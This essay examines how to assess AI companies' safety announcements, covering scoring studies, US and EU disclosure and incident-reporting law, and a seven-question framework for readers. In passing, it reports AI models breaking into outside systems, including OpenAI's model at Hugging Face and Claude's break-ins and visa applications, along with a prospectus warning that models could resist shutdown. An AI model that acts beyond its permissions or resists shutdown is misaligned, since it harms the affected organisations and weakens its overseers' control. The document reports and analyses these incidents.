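Suppose two companies both write that 40 investigators review every serious alert within a day. This is true of one company, but the other has only four investigators, who review alerts when they have time. No analysis of the text can tell the companies apart, because the sentences are identical. A company may also manage a risk well without disclosing it, perhaps to keep an advantage over competitors, as *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper found that 32 of the world's 100 largest listed companies didn't publicly acknowledge any AI risk, but this doesn't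 prove that all 32 were ignoring the subject.

Researchers can check claims more reliably by comparing them with evidence outside the text. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, compared what 4,892 Chinese listed companies said about their AI abilities with their patents, hiring, research spending and computing equipment. Their system detected exaggeration considerably better than systems that used only text. Some of that improvement may come from how they chose their examples, because they had identified many of the suspected exaggerators by looking for companies that talked a lot about AI and invested little in it. The idea is still sound, and researchers could apply it to safety by comparing a company's claims about its investigators with its job advertisements and staff lists.

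### Do the methods agree?

Only some of these methods produce scores for more than one company. The table shows the four large American developers that have at least two of these scores.

| Company | White House commitments | *AI Safety Index* | STREAM criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C (2.28) | 11 of 20 on one test |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ (2.66) | At most 11 of 23 on any test |
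| Google | 76.7% | C (2.01) | At most 5 of 19 on any test |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ (1.32) | Not assessed |

All the scores put OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of Google, and Google ahead of Meta, but they don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic does better. OpenAI's lead on the White House commitments comes from one question out of 30, in a study whose scorers initially disagreed on a quarter of the answers. The Future of Life Institute puts Anthropic ahead by 0.38 points, a larger gap, but one based on the judgement of seven people.

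This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three sets of scores depend mainly on documents that the companies wrote. A company that publishes a lot will therefore tend to do well in each. The agreement shows that the scorers read the documents similarly, but they would all be misled if the documents were inaccurate.

METR's reviews are less vulnerable to this, but they can't yet be used to rank companies. Most of those described here concern Anthropic, which has let METR examine and criticise its risk reports. Anthropic may have the most critical reviews only because it has submitted to the most reviews, so the count doesn't show that it is the least safe company.

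METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, comes closest to a fair comparison. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies hadn't removed anything important to its conclusions. METR now has people embedded at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it gets similar access at each, it could ask both companies the same questions and publish the answers side by side.

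## Can law make safety statements truthful and complete?

METR can only question companies that give it access. Governments have more power, because they can punish a company for misleading people or order it to report facts it would rather not disclose. They need both powers, since a ban on misleading statements mostly doesn't cover what a company leaves out. For example, Firm B, the invented company that stopped 30 out of 100 misuse campaigns and published ten of them, said nothing false.

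### Bans on misleading statements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the law aimed most directly at AI companies' safety claims. It forbids developers of the most powerful models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models, or about how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they do. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

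The law covers less than it seems to. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A company that lied about whether its model could help build a biological weapon could be breaking the law, but one that invented a story about banning romance scammers probably wouldn't be. The fines are also small. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per event, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

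Consumer law is broader, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim about almost any product if the claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised its tool for spotting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found the tool to be 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance. An AI company would run the same legal risk if it claimed to catch 98% of hackers, so it has another reason not to publish a figure.

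The FTC has been more reluctant to call silence deceptive. In 1984 it ruled on International Harvester, which had not properly warned farmers that hot fuel could erupt from its tractors' tanks. The FTC found that the company's silence was not deceptive, but was unfair because the injuries were serious and a warning would have been cheap. A threat report that omits the hackers a company missed is very different from that case.

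Securities law makes a similar distinction. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over a "pure omission", but they can sue over a half-truth, meaning a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake. Not telling his parents about it is a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth.

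Telling investors half-truths can cost a company money. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for years. Google's owner, Alphabet, then told investors that its list of risks had not materially changed. An appeals court allowed a shareholder lawsuit to proceed, and Alphabet settled for $350 million.

Most AI cases so far have been about companies exaggerating their technology, which regulators call "AI-washing". In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't. The same rules could apply to a false safety claim that affected investors' decisions. But shareholders who sued Firm B for fraud would have to show that its ten success stories implied something false about its failures, and that it knew this or was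 reckless. Firm B would be protected because it has seen only the 30 campaigns it stopped and doesn't know about any it missed.

### Why "we take safety seriously" is a safe thing to say

Courts usually dismiss complaints about vague self-praise, which lawyers call puffery. The health insurer Cigna had told investors that it had policies and procedures for obeying the rules, and its code of ethics stressed integrity. US officials then suspended it from enrolling new customers in its Medicare plans because of serious failures. In 2019 an appeals court threw out the shareholders' suit, ruling that no reasonable investor would have relied on such generic statements.

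The reasoning is sensible, because nobody can prove that a company doesn't take safety seriously. But it makes the statements least useful to outsiders the safest to publish. A lawyer checking a draft announcement will prefer "we have robust monitoring" to "40 investigators review every serious alert within a day".

Eight state attorneys general are testing how far this protection goes in separate suits against OpenAI, mostly over young users, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Idaho's attorney general has made safetywashing a legal claim, accusing OpenAI of misleading the public "into believing that OpenAI is a responsible actor" and arguing that the resulting trust brought in more users and revenue. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading" protections for different age groups. A court could well treat "responsible actor" as puffery. The states would then need to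 find specific false claims, such as a promise that a particular safeguard worked.

SB 53 partly avoids the problem by holding large developers to their own frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities "high", and the group said the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. No penalty seems to have followed.

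If the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI was relying on its own poor drafting. A company can also loosen its framework without breaking SB 53 if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Clear promises are easier to enforce, so the law gives companies some reason to avoid them.

### Duties to report

To deal with companies' silence about safety, a law has to specify which facts they must report, how soon and to whom. Governments have made four main attempts at this.

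| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Recipient | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Catastrophic harm; deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control; some dangerous deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, an authority such as the police | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
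| New York's RAISE Act (due to take effect in January 2027) | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report from that office |
| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026) | Serious incidents, such as deaths, disruption of vital infrastructure or serious damage to property | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |
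| White House statement (October 2026) | "Incidents involving their models" | "Immediately" | Federal officials | No set procedure |

Whether a company must report an incident depends on how the law defines one, as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face shows. A Californian official told Mission Local that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Nobody had been hurt, and California's SB 53 covers only a short list of incidents outside safety tests. The European code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is hurt, which may be why OpenAI did notify the EU. But *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research group GovAI, points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation. Nor do they require companies to share what they learn with other developers. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses and accidents during training,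 testing and internal use.

California's legislators had considered a tougher version of the law. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns.

These reports to officials don't inform the public, because California exempts them from its public-records law. Secrecy is sometimes justified, because a detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat the escape, and companies may be franker in private. But the public then has to rely on the company's own announcement. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI also let in outside investigators, but Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew.

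Officials who have seen a private report can at least contradict a misleading public one. The State Department did something like this when it disclosed that Claude had submitted visa applications, a detail missing from Anthropic's account.

### "Not optional"

The White House requirement is both the broadest and the weakest of the four. In the full statement, which Curi and colleagues published, the White House told all AI companies that delay "will not be tolerated". The statement doesn't define an incident, name a law that makes reporting compulsory, or set a penalty. But in it the White House also told Anthropic to be fully transparent with "the entities involved and the public". That went further than the administration's earlier plan for overseeing advanced models, which had no process for reporting incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

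The follow-up has mostly been voluntary. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force behind the statement discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, though it assigned a defence official to build a reporting system. The next day, federal agencies published incident-response practices that companies do not have to follow, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reported that companies still decide "how, when, and what to report".

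In December the task force and AI companies set deadlines for four goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord behind these deadlines is nonbinding. Outsiders will be able to see whether the companies hire auditors but can't force them to. Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department issued guidance on the same day, promising to prosecute AI misconduct under existing law but refusing to act as a "general regulator".

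Congress could require companies to report incidents. The proposed *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give them 72 hours to do so. Even a strong law for large developers would miss some dangers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that freely downloadable models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The model's developer might not know if a criminal released such a worm, so Matias and Zhang argue for independent incident reporting.

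### What companies write when they have to

American public companies must warn investors about their main risks in annual reports, and these reports give some idea of what compulsory disclosure produces. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of them, from over 7,000 companies, for terms such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024.

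The duty to describe significant risks existed throughout those years, so it can't explain the rise by itself. AI spread quickly over the same period, and the regulator repeatedly warned companies about AI-washing. Still, the average company wrote only 2.7 sentences about AI risk in 2024. The researchers read 444 such sentences from 50 companies and found that many were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. Companies most often mentioned legal and competitive risks, such as new regulations or rivals with better AI. Those risks matter to shareholders, whom the reports are for, but the public can learn little from them about whether a product is dangerous.

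Vague warnings also help protect a company legally. If it has listed every conceivable danger, its shareholders will find it harder to claim later that they weren't warned.

But the threat of a lawsuit can make companies describe risks bluntly. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and its investors will be able to sue if its registration statement omits required facts, even if the omission doesn't make anything else in it misleading. According to an article by the economist Jeffrey Sachs on Common Dreams, which cites Reuters, a draft of the prospectus warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that Anthropic's own models could "resist shutdown". A publicist wouldn't choose those words to promote shares. But the warnings describe what could happen, and investors would learn more from a count of incidents so far.

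### The risk of naming names

Legal liability can also discourage companies from publishing useful facts. In December 2025, Koi Security published a report on a Chinese hacking operation it called DarkSpectre. The report listed web addresses belonging to MeetingTV, a small videoconferencing company, as part of the hackers' infrastructure, and other security firms then blocked MeetingTV's services. According to Techzine's *Koi Security sued over alleged AI-generated report*, MeetingTV's chief executive, Michael Robertson, says Koi never contacted him before publication and he learned of the report only when he investigated the blocks.

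Koi corrected the report in February, removing one address and admitting that it had "no evidence" connecting that address to the hackers. MeetingTV sued in March. It argues that a browser extension central to Koi's reasoning isn't among those the report lists, and suspects that an AI model invented the link. Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* notes that the court filings contain no direct evidence of this. Koi says that security research is protected speech, that it never accused MeetingTV of being the hacker, and that firms may have blocked MeetingTV for other reasons, including earlier complaints.

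AI companies have reason to pay attention to the case, whoever wins. Defenders need the web addresses in a threat report, but a wrong one can cut off an innocent business. By June only some security firms had softened their warnings about MeetingTV, so a correction doesn't undo all the damage. A cautious company might leave out the addresses, as Anthropic did in its public report on GTG-1002, though it gave other reasons. It could instead contact businesses before naming them, have a person check each link, and send corrections to everyone who received the original list.

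Companies also face less legal risk in naming a foreign government than in naming a business that helped it, even when defenders could do more with the business's name. A Chinese intelligence unit is very unlikely to sue OpenAI for describing the unit's work, but a hosting firm or a consultancy might.

A company that admits its own accidents takes a similar risk. Kansas's suit against OpenAI, which lawyers at other AI companies will have noticed, relies partly on incidents OpenAI itself disclosed, including models that hacked other companies. In November the White House task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report serious incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, which cites an unnamed official. This protection would probably lead to more reports, but it could also let a careless company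 escape punishment by confessing. GovAI suggests testing the idea while requiring independent investigations of the worst incidents, so that a company that reports early can't decide how much investigators find out.

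## How can a reader judge a single safety announcement?

No law yet makes an AI company publish a full record of its failures, and few people can question its engineers as METR does. Most readers have only the announcement and what others have written about it. They can still learn a lot by asking seven questions:

1. Could anyone show that the claim is false?
2. Can other people act on it?
3. Has anyone with independent access confirmed it?
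4. Does it include failures and totals?
5. Did it cost the company something?
6. Does it bind the company's future conduct?
7. Did the company publish promptly, and what else was in the news?

The answers help separate substantive announcements from promotional ones, but they don't measure how safe a company is. A company that knows the questions can also prepare flattering answers to most of them.

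### Checking the claim and using it

A reader can check whether the announcement makes a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "on 3 March we closed 40 accounts that used this domain". "We take misuse seriously" is too vague to disprove. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* suggests a similar test for the documents released with new models: an outside reader should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to the safety claim, and from there to the precautions and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader has to trust the company's judgement, however candid the document is.

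Companies can appear open in this way by giving precise figures or publishing long documents. Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of GTG-1002's work sounds precise, but nobody can disprove it without knowing what Anthropic counted. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 is 13 pages long, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), and the safety document for Claude Mythos Preview is 244 pages long, according to University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. The longer document can contain more claims that could be proved wrong, but a reader still has to find them.

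It matters who can act on the information a company publishes. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes snippets of malicious code and of the hackers' prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Another AI company could look for similar prompts on its own platform, but a hospital has no prompt records to search.

A list of technical traces, or indicators of compromise, can also add little. If a company publishes 500 web addresses and defenders were already blocking 490 of them, the report gives them only ten new ones. Readers should look at the list itself, because summaries can misdescribe it. Maier (2026) wrote in *AI in the Crosshairs* that the September report supplied indicators of compromise for each case, but the report has none for the Chinese-speaking group in Changsha.

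Confirmation is strongest when it comes from someone who saw evidence the company didn't select and was free to contradict the company. A reader who finds the GTG-1002 story in MITRE's catalogue, a congressional letter and a dozen newspapers could mistake repetition for confirmation and count 14 sources instead of one. A company can also weaken a review by picking a friendly reviewer or keeping a veto over what the reviewer publishes.

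American intelligence agencies have long had to judge claims from secret sources. Their standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumption and consider other explanations. AI companies don't have to follow it, but readers can use it to judge their announcements. Anthropic's page about threat intelligence, for example, promises to identify culprits "where the evidence allows". In November 2025 the company expressed high confidence that China had sponsored GTG-1002, but it didn't publish its reasons, so the claim would probably have fallen short of the directive's standard.

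### Failures, totals and timing

Readers need failures and totals because two companies with very different records can publish the same ten success stories. But a company can choose a flattering total. Suppose a company handled three million conversations in a year and later learned that it had missed 12 of the 40 hacking campaigns it now knows about. It could truthfully report a failure in 30% of campaigns or in 0.0004% of conversations. It could also choose to disclose a trivial failure.

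If a company can't give a total, it can at least explain how it chose its cases. Anthropic did this fairly well for its study of 832 banned accounts. It gave the period covered, the rules the users had broken, and the mix of automated safeguards and investigations that found the accounts.

Prompt publication matters because attackers abandon servers and change their methods. The September 2026 report covered activity that Anthropic had disrupted since December 2025, so some of it was about nine months old. The company may have warned its partners earlier, but everyone else got some outdated information. A company can also publish too quickly. Anthropic had to correct its figure for the speed of GTG-1002's attack.

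An awkward publication date is a reason to look for better evidence that a safety announcement was public relations, such as an internal message about the timing, but it is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic published that September report the day after admitting that it had missed a fourth break-in by Claude, and eight days after Axios described its preparations to sell shares. But a report of more than 140 pages could not have been written overnight, and bad news about AI companies was very common that year. If there was bad news in three weeks out of four, a report published on a random date would have a 75% chance of landing in such a week.

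### What the company gave up

In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the theory of costly signals to AI. It used four kinds that the political scientist Kai Quek had set out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*:

- **Tying hands** means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test AI models.
- **Sunk costs** are expenses that a company pays at the start and can't recover, such as the cost of building a testing facility.
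- **Installment costs** fall due later, as when a company agrees to years of outside verification.
- **Reducible costs** come at the start too, but the company can earn them back. Research into making models easier to understand may eventually produce a better product.

CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something "if they back down". A public promise fits this definition better than a testing facility does, because the money spent on the facility is gone whether or not the company keeps its word. Readers can therefore ask separately what a company has already given up and what it would lose by changing its mind.

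The CSET paper discusses OpenAI, which published a document about GPT-4's risks when it released the model, and Anthropic, which held back its first chatbot until another company had released a similar one. The paper treats Anthropic's delay as an installment cost because the company gave up future revenue. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* describes the paper as praising Anthropic for the delay. The delay is good evidence of caution only if the chatbot was otherwise ready to sell, which outsiders would have found hard to check.

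Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board when she praised its competitor Anthropic. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reports her allegation that Altman was enraged and lied to other directors to try to push her out. Whether or not her allegation is true, she had little to gain at OpenAI by praising Anthropic, so her opinion is hard to dismiss as corporate loyalty.

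Companies can exaggerate what they sacrifice for safety. A company with only enough computers to serve 50 customers gives up nothing by announcing that it will accept only 50 for safety reasons. The title of one commentary, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, expresses this suspicion. Officials may be especially easy to impress because, as CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns, companies and governments may think about costs differently.

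A sacrifice for safety is more convincing when the company doesn't advertise it. During a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, accepts this as limited evidence that the committee is trying to do its job, an assessment that is more credible from a critic than from an OpenAI press release.

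### Whether the promise will last

A promise is worth more if it has a date, a test for whether the company has kept it, and a penalty if it hasn't. "We will finish by June" has a date and a test but no penalty, while "we will move as quickly as is practical" has none of the three. Companies can weaken a firm promise by putting exceptions in the small print or rewriting it later.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines why such promises fail. It discusses governments that might use powerful AI against other countries, but both of the main problems it identifies also apply to companies. The first is that the reward for breaking a promise may grow. A state with bad intentions could pretend to be restrained until it had an overwhelming advantage, then break its word. Similarly, a fine of $1 million might deter a start-up but not a company that expects to earn billions from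 a new model.

Second, a company's intentions can change, often because different people take charge. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four people in senior safety or ethics jobs who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems. Their successors may be just as careful, but outsiders who trusted a promise because of those four people have reason to reconsider.

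Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, which shows that a promise may do little to bind a company that wrote it alone. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer suited it, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. A more charitable reader could say that Anthropic was honest to withdraw a promise it no longer expected to keep. On either view, people were wrong to rely on the original pledge.

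### How far an answer should change a reader's mind

A company counts here as substantive or promotional according to the kind of announcement it usually makes. An answer is informative only if the two kinds of company would tend to give different ones. Imagine 100 companies of each kind, so that one picked at random has a 50% chance of being substantive.

Suppose 90 of the substantive companies and 80 of the promotional ones publish a threat report without checkable detail. Of these 170 reports, 90 (53%) come from substantive companies. Reading one should therefore raise a reader's estimate that the company is substantive only from 50% to 53%.

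Now suppose that 60 substantive companies but only 10 promotional ones disclose something unfavourable that outsiders can check, such as a dated admission that their monitoring missed a fraud ring. Of those 70 companies, 60 are substantive, so the estimated chance that a company making such a disclosure is substantive rises to 86%.

How far the evidence should move a reader's estimate depends on the ratio between the two groups' percentages. That ratio is 90 to 80, or 1.125, in the first case, which barely changes the estimate, and six in the second. If only 6% of substantive companies and 1% of promotional ones made such an admission, the estimate would still be 86%, because the ratio would still be six.

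A more sceptical reader can use the same ratio. If they start with a 20% chance that the company is substantive, their odds are one to four. Multiplying by six gives odds of six to four, or a 60% chance.

A reader can also learn something when a company doesn't publish a threat report. In this example, 10 substantive companies and 20 promotional ones publish none, so a company without a report has a 33% chance of being substantive. Staying silent lowers a company's apparent chance of being substantive by 17 points, while publishing raises it by only three. A company may therefore publish mainly to avoid looking worse than the others.

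After a company's first vague report, later ones add almost nothing, because a company that has published one will probably publish the next, whichever kind of company it is. Multiplying by 1.125 for each of ten reports would therefore overstate the evidence, raising the estimate to 76%.

All these percentages are judgements, because nobody has measured them. A reader who thinks that warnings of danger are good marketing might guess that 40 promotional companies would make the adverse disclosure, which would lower the estimate from 86% to 60%. If admissions start to earn trust, promotional companies will also make more of them, and each admission will be weaker evidence.

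### Five announcements compared

The table applies the questions to five cases described earlier. The last case is OpenAI's report to the FBI about a Florida man who threatened to kill his former girlfriend.

| Question | GTG-1002 report (2025) | Threat report (September 2026) | Mythos Preview | Cryptography statement | Florida referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could anyone show it was false? | Hardly | Yes, in some cases | Yes, by testing the model | Partly | Yes, in court |
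| Can others act on it? | Barely | Yes, in some cases | Yes, with access to the model | Yes, by changing encryption | Yes, the police did |
| Independent confirmation? | None in public | Some, from Microsoft | Yes, of the danger | Yes, without details | Yes, of the threats |
| Failures and totals? | Some failures, no totals | Some failures, no totals | No figure for attacks prevented | Neither | Neither |
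| Cost to the company? | Some embarrassment | Some embarrassment | Some lost sales | Faster change of encryption | Little |
| Binds future conduct? | No | No | Barely | Yes, with a 2027 deadline | No |
| Prompt? | About two months after detection | Up to nine months after disruption | Yes, before any general release | Unknown | Public three months after the arrest |

Adding up the answers would be a mistake because the questions aren't equally important, and some hardly apply in some cases. For example, an announcement about a police referral can't and shouldn't include web addresses for readers to search for.

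Readers could disagree most about the cryptography statement. A cryptographer may see nothing to test, while a network engineer may be satisfied with a deadline that anyone can check. Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, so readers can't tell how promptly they spoke up. Both companies consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, which will reassure readers who trust the NSA but may make others wonder what the agency wanted left out.

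Other news made this announcement harder to interpret. Martin reports that Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on next-generation encryption two days before the American warning. Britain's cybersecurity agency had to tell journalists that the new discovery was "not in the same ballpark".

Readers may also disagree about whether withholding Mythos Preview was a sacrifice or good publicity, and the history of GPT-2 supports either view. Jack Clark, who publicly argued for holding back GPT-2 in 2019, later co-founded Anthropic. That may mean he and his colleagues have been worried about powerful models for years, or that they learned early how much publicity a withheld model attracts.

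The Florida case looks like the best confirmed of the five, because it produced court records and a guilty plea. But IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of a *USA Today* story, reports that the man faced up to 25 years in prison and got eight years of probation in a plea bargain. His plea is good evidence that he made threats, but weaker evidence that he would have carried them out. An officer who saw the chat records said they contained only the man's messages, so outsiders can't see how ChatGPT responded, which is the part most likely to embarrass OpenAI.

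The timing is unclear too. The man began confiding in ChatGPT in March, and federal agents gave the sheriff's office two months of his chats in May. The account doesn't give the date of OpenAI's report to the FBI, so a reader can't tell whether the company acted quickly or waited too long.

The timing of Anthropic's referral of a Florida woman in September was clearer. According to Dellinger's *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (2026), she allegedly threatened a sheriff's office on 26 and 27 September, and deputies arrested her before the end of the month. Hers was at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August, according to a headline linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), though the companies could supply the actual total.

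### Believing everything and believing nothing

Some readers believe whatever a company publishes. They treat a ban as proof that the harm stopped, or a dramatic case as proof that a model is powerful.

Readers who dismiss every disclosure as marketing remove the reward for candour. Admitting a monitoring failure brings bad publicity, so a company benefits only if readers give it enough credit for honesty to outweigh the damage. If they call the admission a stunt, the company will keep quiet next time. It will still publish success stories, because they do almost no harm to its reputation.

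A reader can credit a company for admitting a failure and still blame it for the failure. For example, OpenAI said in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Khlaaf used OpenAI's and Anthropic's admissions about their models' break-ins to question whether such companies should help the American military design guardrails. That is a fair use of the information, and it shows that these disclosures do have a downside for the companies.

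Accusations of marketing deserve the same questions as the announcements. Axios reported Altman's charge of "fear-based marketing" alongside a leaked memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer alleged that Anthropic had overstated its revenue. The marketing charge is much harder to disprove than the revenue allegation, which at least someone with access to Anthropic's accounts could check.

People can also act on an announcement without deciding whether they believe it. A hospital that spends an hour searching its records for a published web address loses very little if the company was exaggerating. Blocking the address is riskier, because it may belong to an innocent business like MeetingTV. A legislator who wants to write a law around a single case should demand much stronger evidence than the hospital needs for either step.

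Toner has avoided both errors. In 2024 she accused Altman of years of dishonesty, but when OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, she called the pause a positive sign. Axios added that nothing guaranteed OpenAI or Anthropic would give themselves enough time before moving ahead.
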